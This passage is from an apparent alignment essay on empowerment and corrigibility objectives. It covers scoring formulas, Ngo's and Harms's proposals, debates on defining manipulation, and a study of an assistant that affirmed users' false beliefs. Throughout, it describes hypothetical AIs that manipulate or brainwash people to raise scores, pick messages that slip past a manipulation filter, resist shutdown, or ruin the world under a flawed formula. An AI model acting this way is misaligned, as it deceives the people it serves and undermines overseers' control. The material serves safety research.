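Suppose a person is equally interested in four goals. One already holds, and they could reach each of the others with probability 0.5. With $\zeta = 2$, their weighted power is

$$\log_2\left(\tfrac14 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac14 \times 0.5^2\right) = \log_2 0.4375 \approx -1.19 \text{ bits}.$$

If the AI persuades them to want only the goal that already holds, the sum becomes $1 \times 1^2$ and the score rises to 0, although nothing else in the world has changed. The table compares this with real help:

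| What the AI does | Weighted power (bits) | Unweighted power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.19 | 0.81 |
| Makes one more goal certain | −0.68 | 1.32 |
| Makes all the goals certain | 0 | 2 |
| Persuades the person to want only the goal that holds | 0 | 0.81 |

To honestly match the effect of persuasion, the AI would have to make every goal certain. The unweighted measure doesn't reward the persuasion. The weights also remove the reward for having more attainable goals, because the highest possible score is 0 whether a person has a thousand of them or a single wish that has already come true.

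Careful learning doesn't solve this, because once the AI has persuaded the person to want only that one thing, its new weights are accurate. Updating the weights correctly does prevent the AI from planning to mislead itself about what the person wants. An ideal reasoner can't expect to shift its own opinion in a chosen direction by picking which evidence to look at, since it will allow for how it picked.

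Designers could instead freeze the weights at their present values and use them to judge every future state. The persuaded person would then still score −1.19 bits, and the AI would gain nothing from the persuasion. However, the AI would also ignore changes of mind that people reached on their own, so it would keep helping a forty-year-old pursue the ambitions they had at twenty. Updating the weights slowly is a compromise, but it would still reward the AI for slow persuasion. Designers could also try to forbid only improper kinds of influence, but Byrnes argues that these are hard to define.

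### Averaging over goals the person doesn't have

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a measure of empowerment that doesn't depend on what the person currently wants. In a short forum post, he suggested that there might be a way to define empowerment so that an AI pursuing it would also be corrigible, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it or switch it off. He started from the idea that an AI that only maximised people's ability to achieve goals would never let them spend that ability. For example, it would guard their savings for ever, so the savings would be of no use to them.

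Ngo's solution is to draw a goal from some distribution $G$, imagine an intervention that gives the person that goal, and work out how well they would achieve it with the AI behaving as it does. Their power is their average success over goals drawn from $G$. If the AI keeps the savings locked up, the person would fail whether they were given the goal of buying a boat or of travelling, so the average is low. An AI that maximised this average would have to let people pursue their goals while keeping them from wrecking their prospects. The balance would depend on $G$, but Ngo hopes that it wouldn't depend on the details, especially if the AI stopped short of full maximisation or planned on pessimistic assumptions.

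This removes the reward for persuasion in the example with four goals. If $G$ gives each goal the same chance, the average probability of success is $(1 + 3 \times 0.5)/4 = 0.625$, whatever the AI talks the person into wanting. Because the average has no exponent, it is also higher for four goals at 0.5 than for two at 0.9. Another comment in the thread points out a further advantage over an AI that is only uncertain about what people want, which has a reason to defer to them only until it finds out. With Ngo's measure, the AI chooses a policy by how it would perform across all the hypothetical goals, so it never stops taking any of them into account.

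Ngo acknowledged that the hypothetical cases aren't well defined. One of his examples is a world where humans value paperclips instead of love. Given how evolution works, this couldn't easily happen, and it may be meaningless to ask what the AI would do there. If the intervention overwrites the person's goal, the AI's best policy is something like waiting until the person's goals change suddenly and for no reason, then working hard for the new ones. People's goals rarely change like that, so such an AI might do very little for anybody. Ngo answered that treating someone as an agent already involves being able to imagine them pursuing something else, so these hypotheticals are no stranger than many others.

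Another commenter asked what Ngo meant by "the human". The measure might work for ideal agents that nothing can alter from inside, but a superintelligence could probably hack a person's mind so that they valued only power. It would not have to forbid them to give up power, because they would never choose to, even though they still could. Averaging over hypothetical goals doesn't detect this, because each hypothetical goal replaces the one the AI has planted. In the hypothetical cases, the person spends their money on boats and travel, so the score stays high while the real person hoards. If the AI also counts power at later times, the hoarding raises its score, just as the person talked out of the home ended up with more rooms.

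Ngo agreed that many concepts become fragile when superintelligence is involved. He thought empowerment might stay robust for longer than corrigibility, which he regards as a much less natural concept, but this comparison doesn't answer the objection.

The same commenter described a "control panel of the universe" that can bring about anything. An AI gives somebody this panel and all the information needed to operate it, but the person isn't intelligent enough to use it. They technically have as much power as anyone could have, but most of the buttons they are likely to press make more paperclips.

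Ngo wasn't too worried about this, because any model of a rational agent has to allow for limited intelligence, or none of the agent's actions would make sense. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the panel has 1,024 buttons, each with its own outcome, and the person can only press one at random. Channel capacity is 10 bits. If each outcome is a possible goal and none of them holds yet, the person would reach any given goal with probability 1/1,024, and with $\zeta = 2$ their goal-attainment power is

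$$\log_2\left(1{,}024 \times \frac{1}{1{,}024^2}\right) = -10 \text{ bits}.$$

Heitzig and Potham chose $\zeta = 2$ partly for its symmetry, since someone who fully controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs has $\log_2 k$ bits and someone who leaves it to pure chance has $-\log_2 k$ bits. But an AI whose behaviour model overestimated the person's skill would hand over the panel and give itself a high score.

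### Conversations that distort beliefs and values

These worries all assume that an AI can change what people believe or want by talking to them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Nobody had trained Claude to maximise empowerment. Developers typically train such assistants to predict text and then adjust them, partly with a preference model that has learned which answers people like. The study therefore can't show what an AI with an empowerment objective would do, but it shows what can happen to people's beliefs and choices in ordinary use.

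Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. People's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from none to severe, and the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

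Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The study covers only one company's product, so other assistants may do better or worse.

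The assistant seldom invented falsehoods. More often it agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, for example that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. The user then built on each confirmation. In conversations about values, people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and accepted the assistant's answer. In other conversations, people asked it to write complete messages to a partner or relative and appeared to use them word for word.

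The potential for distortion doesn't always lead to harm, since someone who asks for help with a difficult message may send exactly what they mean. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. Users had apparently adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent the assistant's messages came back and said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of distorted values in this sample, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. They think the true rates are probably higher.

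User approval was a poor safeguard. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where people had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. The researchers also tested a preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit responses that take over the user's judgment. Choosing the model's highest-rated response from up to 32 didn't reduce the rate of such responses, or raise it much. An AI that learned its goal weights from user approval would rely on similar evidence.

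An empowerment score might not detect these harms either. Sharma and colleagues stress that their definition concerns what actually happens to people, not what they are capable of. In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an assistant to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, then submits the draft even though it doesn't reflect the person's position. The person could have written their own comment, and still could next time, so their channel capacity is unchanged.

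## Whether a precise definition could separate advice from manipulation

An assistant that drafts a comment for a busy person may be saving them time or putting its own opinion under their name. Designers could add a rule to the objective that forbids manipulation but leaves the assistant free to inform and advise. That rule would need a definition of manipulation, and an AI trying to raise its score will find any forms of manipulation the definition doesn't cover. Byrnes reviews candidate definitions in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) and guesses that no adequate one exists.

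Byrnes is looking for what John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, calls a True Name, a formulation precise enough to hold up when a powerful optimiser searches for loopholes and when the AI's understanding of the world changes. He wants one because he is working out what should motivate a future AI that learns the way a brain does. He would give it both a wish for people to feel good and a kind of pride in respecting their preferences and norms. The wish alone might lead it to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. The pride should prevent this, but norms can change, and the AI might gradually shift them towards a similar outcome without ever breaking one, which a firm concept of manipulation would rule out.

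### A will without causes

Byrnes thinks the everyday concept depends on a mistaken picture of choice. When we watch somebody drink coffee, we can't predict exactly how their hand will move, but we can predict that the coffee will reach their mouth. We explain this by saying that they want the coffee, and we look no further. If we then discover what caused the want, the choice seems less like theirs. A hungry person who learns about ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases, may feel that the hormone is controlling them.

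In this picture, a person has power when their uncaused will is fulfilled, and is manipulated when their action comes from someone else's will instead. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, we blame Bob for the result. Similarly, an AI could avoid shutdown by disabling its off switch or by talking its supervisor out of using it, and most people would think both undermine the supervisor's control. Byrnes adds that we also tend to call influence "counsel" when we approve of it and "manipulation" when we don't.

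The picture becomes less useful as an AI gets better at modelling people. A programmer fixing a user interface doesn't wonder whether the software is free to be itself. An AI that can predict a person's response to every possible sentence will correctly see that even the person's deepest wishes have causes, including its own sentences. Byrnes expects such an AI to plan with this better model, which has no obvious place for the concept of manipulation.

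People can work around a false intuition by using a different model. The moon seems to follow us when we walk at night, but NASA engineers don't use that intuition to calculate lunar trajectories. An AI that likewise switched to a different model of people would no longer be using the concept of manipulation, which belongs to the intuitive model. Byrnes isn't reassured by humans who are good at influencing others either. He thinks they mostly make full use of the skill and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership.

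Some commenters objected that manipulation has nothing to do with an uncaused will. One described deception in purely causal terms, as A telling H something false, H acting on it, and the result serving A's preferences. Byrnes answered that a confused everyday concept can have much in common with a similar, well-defined concept, and that he had been looking for one. His theory about free will therefore matters less than his search for a workable definition. Deception is also the easier part of the problem, because whether a statement is false doesn't depend on what the person wants. A definition also has to deal with true statements, and with influence that changes what the person wants.

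Checking a person's state of mind may not be enough to rule out manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation* criticises the common view that online technologies take away users' autonomy by manipulating them, and argues that a fully autonomous person can still be manipulated. If so, an AI could confirm that somebody reasons well and acts on their own values, and still miss that it had manipulated them.

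### Comparing the person with someone the AI didn't influence

One test compares what a person values now with what they would have valued if the AI had done nothing. The AI researcher Max Harms suggested this as a stopgap in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), but acknowledged that it penalises good influence as well as bad. Even a talk about the history of philosophy could count against the AI. Byrnes thought the problem was worse than that, because telling somebody a plain fact can change what they want.

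Harms replied in the comments that the test concerns terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not the plans that follow from them. Under this test, an AI may tell you that the shop is closed, which changes your plan to go there, but it may not change how much you care about pigs by telling you intense stories about their suffering. Harms had recently found a road closed on the drive home, and taking a detour changed the plan but not the wish to get home. Byrnes then edited his post to say that he might have overstated the objection, though he still had no idea how to give a brain-like AI a goal that depends on this distinction.

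Harms's distinction permits a lot of ordinary advice, but the pig example is harder to classify. Suppose somebody cares about suffering in general and has never thought about farms. If their terminal value is that animals should suffer less, the stories only correct a belief, but if it is a particular level of concern for pigs, the stories change a value. The person may never have decided which it is, so the answer would depend on the AI's model of them. Harms also allows an exception when a story is needed to counteract some other pressure and bring the person closer to the values they would have had without the AI. This exception lets the AI persuade the person towards its own estimate of those values.

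Another test counts influence as advice if it moves a person towards what they would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions, and as manipulation if it moves them away. Byrnes considers this worth exploring, but he isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result or that we would like it. A person might go mad given literally infinite time. An AI that served the imagined conclusions might also resist correction by the actual person. Here too, Byrnes doesn't know what training would motivate an AI to follow the test.

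A commenter who had low confidence in the details described a related proposal from the Alignment Research Center. The AI considers every action it might take and the future selves a person could become as a result, and it takes an action only if those selves, on balance, would approve of it. Suppose an advertisement could persuade somebody to want a world full of paperclips. The self who had seen the advertisement would approve, but nearly all the others would be horrified to learn what that world was like, so the AI wouldn't show it.

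The commenter tried the method on experiences that change how much somebody cares about cats compared with dogs. If the $t$-th experience can move this weight by $1/2^t$ in either direction, the weights of the person's future selves are spread evenly from 1 below the present value to 1 above. Their average is the present value, so the AI has little room to push either way. But suppose there is only one such experience, and it moves the weight by 1 towards cats. The average then moves by 0.5 if half of the AI's possible courses of action include the experience, and by 0.1 if a tenth do. The designers' assumptions about which actions are typical therefore affect what the person ends up valuing. The commenter guessed that the method would break down for very intelligent systems unless the person could pass the judgement to an AI that was already trustworthy.

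People also have opinions about which of their future opinions to trust. Many refuse heroin even though they predict they would enjoy it and want more. Another commenter suggested calling a change "legitimate" if the person would regard the resulting opinion as a better guide than their present one. This definition excludes changes caused by getting drunk or forgetting. Developers might then train a fast AI to predict where a person's slow, trusted deliberation would lead. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" was probably a better word than "not manipulative", but thought it referred to a complicated mixture of human wishes and wasn't a True Name. An AI would still have to learn from people which changes they accept.

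### An AI that doesn't care what the person concludes

Designers could instead look at how the AI chooses its words. It might provide relevant information without preferring that the person end up wanting any particular thing. The person might still change their mind, but the AI wouldn't have chosen the information for that purpose. Byrnes says this fits our intuitions well, but he rejects it because he wants AI to discover important things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. To explain something new and counterintuitive, a teacher has to notice when the listener is confused and look for a better way to put the point. The teacher is then already optimising what the listener believes, and beliefs affect desires.

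One commenter proposed, as a compromise, that the AI try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments but not care whether they accepted the conclusion. If somebody understood an argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI wouldn't press further. This seems to be the most useful suggestion in the discussion, because it matches what we expect of a good expert witness. But the AI still chooses which arguments to explain, and a person can understand every argument on one side without hearing the other. Another commenter observed that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants you to understand, and may feel the same as somebody who is right.

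One commenter suggested that perhaps the conclusion a person reaches through real advice should depend on what that person is like. If an AI wants everyone to love pink ponies, it will adjust its arguments to each person, but we can predict the conclusion without knowing whom it is talking to. This test would also count a maths teacher as manipulative, because all the pupils should get the same answer, and the commenter recognised that good advice can lead different people to the same conclusion. The test is therefore more helpful for questions of taste than for questions of fact.

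Limits on impact don't distinguish advice from manipulation either. A designer might penalise the AI for large effects on the world, hoping these would include changes to somebody's goals, but a doctor's accurate diagnosis can change a life as much as a cult can. Byrnes also considers attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals. He objects that this, like the everyday concept, treats agents as free to choose and ignores what causes their decisions.

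### Wentworth's argument from the parts of a mind

Wentworth replies to Byrnes with an argument about the internal workings of a general intelligence. The best reason he knows for thinking that general intelligence exists at all is that problems divide into subproblems, so a general problem-solver can pass part of its task to a copy of itself. Suppose one copy is working on subgoal A and another on subgoal B. The first might finish sooner if it overwrote the second's goal so that both worked on A. If copies did this all the time, the system could never complete a complicated task, so it needs some constraint that stops its parts from hacking or manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is a natural way to do this, which many systems would arrive at. He calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it gives a reason to expect the constraint without describing it.

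Byrnes applies this to the example of a wet wool sweater. Someone wants to look nice tonight and needs the sweater dry in ten minutes, but a hot dryer would shrink it. Byrnes asks why the part of the mind that is drying the sweater doesn't delete the wish to look nice. He answers that the mind doesn't really have separate parts of this kind. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where you focus on one area but interpret it in the context of the rest. The wish to look nice stays in the background while the person plans how to dry the sweater, so they reject the dryer.

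Wentworth thought this missed the danger. Deleting the wish to look nice wouldn't help dry the sweater, but taking over the attention devoted to that wish might. Byrnes agreed that people get absorbed in a subgoal and forget why they adopted it, and added that they later notice the failure and learn from it. The only lesson he could draw for AI was what many people already regard as the default plan, in which the AI keeps its supervisor's wishes in mind, drops ideas that would offend the supervisor, and tries to do better after a mistake.

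A third commenter defended Wentworth's point even for a mind that does one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string around a finger as a reminder, but won't seriously consider vomiting to get hungrier and buy more. Both plans influence a later self, yet people routinely make the first kind and hardly think of the second. An explanation of how they do this might be useful for AI. Another comment suggested that a mind may plan its trip to the shop in terms that include "turn left at the light" and leave out "brainwash myself". This would suit a route planner, but an assistant acts by producing sentences, and a language that can express good advice can also express manipulation.

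Even if Wentworth is right about the parts of a mind, the constraint might not protect people. The part that sets a subgoal can usually change or cancel it when the larger plan changes, and should be able to. An AI that treated a person as one of its subproblem-solvers could therefore rewrite the person's goals without breaking the constraint. The person would be safer if the AI treated itself as the subproblem-solver and the person as the source of the larger goal. But the AI would then face the original difficulty of learning that goal from someone it can influence.

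### What this means for an empowerment objective

Byrnes also criticises Cannell's proposal that an AI could apply its own concept of empowerment to people. An AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to resist manipulation, which is that there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Humans often don't know what they want in the long run, and they object to manipulation partly because of how someone interferes while they find out. Byrnes doubts that an AI would learn anything about this from its own reasons for resisting manipulation.

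Cannell replied that the passage Byrnes meant in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* was only about technical details of the mathematical definition. He conceded that "empowerment is not the absence of being manipulated", and that an AI might find that manipulating people was the best way to increase their long-term potential. He regards this as a trade-off for every approach to alignment, and one that parents already face with their children. The comparison is fair, but children usually grow up and argue back, while a powerful AI could influence whether people ever objected.

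Channel capacity formalizes the idea of an uncaused will, since it lets a person's actions vary freely and leaves out whatever causes their choices. The calculation is coherent, so Byrnes goes too far if he means that no precise concept of empowerment exists. But manipulation works through the causes that the calculation leaves out.

Suppose one of two bridges is closed each day at random, and a person who wants to cross the river always follows an assistant's advice about which to take. An honest assistant gets them across every time, and one that names a bridge at random gets them across half the time. With both assistants, the person could take either bridge, so their channel capacity is 1 bit. The assistant's message fully determines their choice, so its influence is also 1 bit. Goal-attainment power does differ, because the predicted chance of crossing is 1 with the honest assistant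 and 0.5 with the other. Now suppose the honest assistant persuades the person that they would rather not cross. They could still cross if they wanted to, so neither their channel capacity nor their goal-attainment power falls.

Making people harder to influence wouldn't solve this. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) summarises a proof that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity, which is roughly how much its observations affect its actions. A person with no plasticity couldn't be manipulated, but they also couldn't act on a warning that a bridge was closed.

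If Byrnes is right, designers can't solve the problem by defining the boundary of the person precisely. Even if they specified which body counts, counted only movements that the person's own brain produces, and kept the AI from altering any of this, the AI could still choose its sentences to influence what the person decides to do. It would have a reason to do so whenever changing the person's wishes would lead to states with higher scores, as with the person who wanted the home with two rooms.

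### Whether a rough concept would be enough

Several commenters thought a rough concept of manipulation would be good enough, since people use rough concepts all the time. Some cases are clear, such as when a client agrees to let a therapist or coach change their habits, which turns what might otherwise be manipulation into help. Somebody replied that clients sometimes decide later that a coach manipulated them, so their initial agreement doesn't make everything afterwards acceptable. Still, the concept can be useful even if people disagree about some clients. The models that Sharma and colleagues used could rate conversations roughly as a human did, without a True Name.

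Another commenter proposed that the user tell the AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to report anything doubtful. An AI that likes pink ponies might then admit that it plans to keep presenting futures in ways that make ponies look wonderful, and the user could forbid it. A critic answered that such an AI would look for ways to influence the user that neither the user nor any detector would notice. For example, it might steer the user away from asking the question that would lead them to switch it off.

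A rough concept therefore works less well the harder the AI searches for exceptions. Suppose a filter catches 99% of manipulative messages. If 1% of an ordinary assistant's messages happen to be manipulative, only one message in 10,000 is manipulative and gets through. But an AI with a reason to manipulate could draft 1,000 manipulative messages and send one that passed. If the filter's mistakes are independent, about ten of the drafts would pass, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 23,000.

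The commenter who favoured instructions answered that an AI that really wanted to avoid manipulating people would use all its intelligence to detect manipulation, and would have no more reason to defeat the filter than to fool itself. That may be true, but a bare empowerment objective doesn't provide this motive. If designers add the filter from outside, the AI will gain whenever a manipulative message raises the score and gets past the filter.

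By July 2026, Byrnes had become somewhat more hopeful about an AI that has the motive. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist worries again that the AI will slowly shift society's norms until they permit what it wants. The optimist replies that an AI that takes pride in good conduct needn't be short-sighted, and could notice that its behaviour was changing the culture and disapprove. Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to treat the problem as unsolvable in principle. Such drift could still happen in practice, and he doesn't know how strong each motive would have to be.

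Byrnes is also wary of teaching the concept through approval. An AI that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. He tentatively prefers an AI that enjoys working out the truth and tells people things they don't want to hear, but he expects even this plan to fail. Such an AI could probably convince people of almost anything, so a mistake in its motives could be disastrous.

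Teaching by example can also become less reliable over time. If people keep labelling the AI's behaviour as honest or manipulative, new technology will eventually create situations in which their labels no longer match what they meant. If they stop, the AI will go on learning about the world and may come to interpret the old examples differently. These problems may not be serious in everyday conversation, where people have long experience of one another's lies, flattery and pressure. But people have no such experience with an adviser that can predict how a year of conversations will change them.

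## Max Harms's formula, which scored a hypothetical person

Designers who can't be sure of getting an AI's motives right may at least want it to be corrigible. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off, helps them find its mistakes, and keeps them well enough informed to fix them. In 2024, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed building an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. He called this Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST, and set it out in a series of essays that begins with *0. CAST*.

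Harms wants a single aim because other aims compete with it. An AI that cares about making paperclips has a reason to disable its off switch, since it would make fewer paperclips after being shut down. A CAST system would make paperclips only because the person in charge had told it to. Harms calls this person the principal, the economists' term for someone who delegates work to an agent.

Under CAST, the AI aims to empower the principal to correct flaws in the AI's design, thinking and actions, including the consequences of those actions. Harms has asked whether this amounts to empowering the principal in general, because almost anything a powerful AI could have prevented is a consequence of what it did. If so, CAST is an empowerment objective and has to specify who the principal is.

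### Who counts as the principal

The person talking to an AI isn't always its principal. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Harms imagines someone asking Claude to help set up a biology laboratory, supposedly to develop a vaccine. A corrigible Claude would treat this person as a user and check with its principal, Anthropic, before helping.

In 2024, Harms listed "what counts as the principal?" among the questions that his definition of corrigibility left open, though he sketched an answer. He described an agent as a system with something like values, which takes in information and acts on those values. In his account, an agent keeps its identity while its beliefs, possessions and even body change, but enough disruption to its values can alter or destroy that identity.

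This would let a principal lose a limb, or perhaps a whole body, and stay the principal. It works less well when they change their mind. Suppose the principal comes to doubt a project they once loved and orders the AI to stop. If the AI judges that their values have changed too much, it will treat the order as somebody else's and may ignore it. The sketch includes no limit on how much disruption is acceptable, and Steiner's objection to a resemblance threshold would apply to any figure that designers chose.

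Harms also wrote short stories about a corrigible AI called Cora and its principal, Prince. In one, Cora's concept of a person develops until it seems more natural to distinguish Prince's memories, values and legal identity, among other things. This makes "what Prince wants" ambiguous. Cora treats the change as a probable flaw, warns Prince and keeps as closely as possible to the old concept. When Prince can't follow the philosophy, Cora offers to write down its thoughts and shut down. This seems the right response, but the AI first has to notice the ambiguity, and then has to prefer asking Prince to choosing whichever interpretation suits it.

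A group is a harder case than a single principal. In another story, Prince tells Cora to treat a friend, Harry, as part of the principal. Harry orders Cora to stop listening to Prince, and Cora refuses because Prince hasn't agreed. Harry then orders Cora to shut down so that he can alter it himself. Cora shouts a warning to Prince, checks that Harry is sure, and obeys. One member could therefore remove another from the principal by shutting the AI down and editing it. Harms left open whether a team can really be a principal.

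### How the formula measured power

Harms wanted to measure how much a person's values shape the world through their deliberate actions. His example is a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two foods 15% of the time. On average, her dinner is worth 44.5 to her.

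Harms compares this with what dinner would be worth to Alice if her order followed randomly drawn values instead of her own. Each food is then equally likely, so the average is 13.3. Alice's power is the difference, about 31. With servants who always bring what she orders, it rises to about 57. If the servants read her face and bring her favourite whatever she says, it falls to 0 because her orders make no difference, even though she eats pizza every night.

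The general formula draws two sets of values, $v$ and $v'$, independently from a fixed distribution $Q$ that favours simple values. A set of values gives every outcome a number. If $x$ is the situation, including the AI's behaviour, and $P$ stands for the AI's predictions, then

$$\text{power}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[v(d)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[v(d')\big],$$

where the actions $a, a'$ and the outcomes $d, d'$ come from

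$$a \sim P(\cdot \mid x, v), \quad d \sim P(\cdot \mid x, v', a), \qquad a' \sim P(\cdot \mid x, v'), \quad d' \sim P(\cdot \mid x, v', a').$$

Both averages measure how well the outcome satisfies $v$. The action follows $v$ in the first average and $v'$ in the second, but in both, the values that might show in the person's face are $v'$. The first average therefore describes somebody who holds the values $v'$ but orders what a person with the values $v$ would order. Servants who follow that order will satisfy $v$, but servants who read faces will serve $v'$ in both cases, so the two averages cancel.

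Neither set of values belongs to the real principal. Harms had a reason for this. If the formula used the AI's actual beliefs about the principal's values, an AI that was certain of them would always draw the same values twice and find that the principal had no power. It could then raise the score by making the principal's values more random. Fixing $Q$ in advance removes that incentive. But the person in the formula now has the principal's surroundings and ways of acting, combined with values drawn at random. (Ngo's average over hypothetical goals also replaces the person's own goals, but it doesn't subtract anything.)

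Scoring a hypothetical person instead of the real one had some welcome effects. An AI that was almost certain its principal wanted it to shut down would still wait for the order, because many of the hypothetical people would order something else, and it couldn't respond to them once it was off. It would shut down when the order came. The AI would also gain nothing by forcing everybody to order something easy to supply, such as pizza, which one reader feared it would do. A forced order doesn't depend on the person's values, so it gives them no power.

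With $Q$ fixed, though, the score did not depend on what happened to the principal's real values. Brainwashing would neither directly raise the score nor lower it, so Harms added the stopgap against changing people's values.

Harms first scored the principal separately at each moment and averaged the scores, which caused two problems. If the principal ordered paperclips on the first day, the AI might keep serving that day's principal, however often the principal later changed their mind. It might also refuse to shut down, because later versions of the principal could want its help. Harms therefore preferred to give the present much more weight. A reader asked whether the AI would then rewrite itself so that tomorrow it would still serve only today's principal. Harms thought this depended on what most of the hypothetical people who gave today's order would want, so an unlucky choice of $Q$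 could still lead the AI to serve a past principal.

### A higher score for ruining the world

In 2025, Harms published a serious flaw in the formula, which he had found while working on a toy problem at another researcher's request. To see it, suppose that every action reveals the values behind it, that the AI also knows the person's real values, and that it is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. Its policy is then a function $f$ of the real values and the values expressed by the action, in that order:

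$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))\big].$$

The action always agrees with the person's values in the second term, but often doesn't in the first. An AI that can tell these cases apart can raise its score by making the second term as bad as possible.

In an invented example, two sets of values are equally likely. One favors a world of gardens, and the other favors a world of libraries. Under either set, the favored world is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −1.

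An obedient AI provides whatever the action asks for. The first average is 1, because the action follows $v$ and the outcome is judged by $v$. In the second, the outcome follows $v'$ and matches $v$ only half the time, so the average is 0.5. The obedient AI scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

Now take an AI that obeys when the person's action and values disagree, and ruins the world when they agree. In the first average, they agree half the time by chance, which gives −1, and disagree the other half, which gives 1, so the average is 0. In the second, they always agree, so the average is −1. This AI scores $0 - (-1) = 1$, twice the obedient AI's score.

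Real people's actions usually agree with their values. Somebody who wants gardens asks for gardens, and this AI gives them the ruined world. It would obey them only if they asked for libraries by mistake. The AI earns its high score from hypothetical people who act against their values, while the real principal is nearly always in the situation that the formula subtracts.

Making the ruin worse raises the score further. If the ruined world is worth −100, the obedient AI still scores 0.5, but the other AI scores 50.5. Although the AI sees only $v'$ in the second term, it can pick an outcome that is bad by almost any values. Harms had believed the subtraction was safe because an AI that sees only $v'$ can't do much to harm $v$ in particular. When the two draws happen to be the same, the two terms cancel, so the harm doesn't lower the AI's score.

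Ruining the world can score higher than obeying even if the AI is unsure of the person's values. If it guesses them correctly with probability $q$, and ruins the world whenever the action matches its guess, it scores $1.5q - 0.5$ in the original example, which beats obedience when $q$ is above two thirds. If a ruined world is worth −100, being right 51% of the time is enough. An AI that could learn about the person only from the action would do best by obeying. Under this formula, then, understanding the person better makes the AI more dangerous.

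### The patches Harms considered

The obvious repair is to delete the subtracted term and maximise $\mathbb{E}[v(d)]$ alone. Harms also considered drawing a third set of values, $v^*$, for the subtracted term. In that term, the person would hold $v^*$ but act on $v'$, and the formula would still score the outcome by $v$. Actions and values would then be equally unrelated in both terms, so the AI would gain nothing by checking whether they agreed.

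The table applies all three versions to gardens and libraries. In the third row, the AI can also provide what the person requests through the action but make it worth −1 to anybody with the other values, for example by planting the gardens on the sites of demolished libraries.

| What the AI does | Original formula | Subtracted term deleted | Third draw added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every action | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
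| Ruins the world when action and values agree, and otherwise obeys | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Obeys in a way that people with the other values hate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always provides gardens | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both patches make obedience score higher than ruin, but each has its own problem. Harms had included the subtraction to set a baseline, so that a person with no influence would have no power. Without it, a person whose AI always provides gardens scores 0.5, although nothing they do affects the result.

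His main worry about deleting the term is that orders can be unclear. When an action doesn't reveal the values behind it, the AI does best by serving the values that $Q$ makes most likely. Suppose everybody would ask for a tidy garden in the same words, and eight in ten of the hypothetical people would also want the AI to gather resources for their other projects. The AI might then start gathering resources for a principal who wanted only the garden. It would have a reason to offer the principal a clearer way to express themselves, but Harms still found the incentive to serve the most likely values worrying. One reader thought the shorter formula might be acceptable if designers replaced $Q$ with a learned estimate of the short-term goals people tend to have. This would bring the hypothetical people closer to real ones, but the formula would then rely on another model of the person.

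The third draw makes the formula more complicated and keeps the minus sign, and Harms doubted that the result captured what people mean by power. Because of the minus sign, an AI that spoils the libraries while providing the gardens scores 1 instead of 0.5, as the table's third row shows. Harms had noticed this kind of incentive in 2024 and wasn't sure how much it mattered. A principal who wants gardens may not object, but their neighbours might, and the principal might too after changing their mind.

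Assuming that the AI doesn't know the principal's values doesn't solve the problem. If designers chose the AI's behaviour using a model without that knowledge, and the AI later worked out the values, its behaviour would be unpredictable. Harms concluded that designers would have to teach the AI to ignore what it knew about those values.

Harms discarded the formula and kept it only as a warning. In the 2024 essay, he had already called it "assuredly wrong" and warned against putting it at the heart of an AGI's training, although he suggested trying it on agents in simple games. The error he eventually found was simple, but none of the researchers who had read the work seemed to have noticed it. Harms says few people had checked the mathematics and, as far as he knows, no colleague at MIRI had examined it seriously. He now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything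 that represents human values, even hypothetical ones.

### Identifying the principal without the formula

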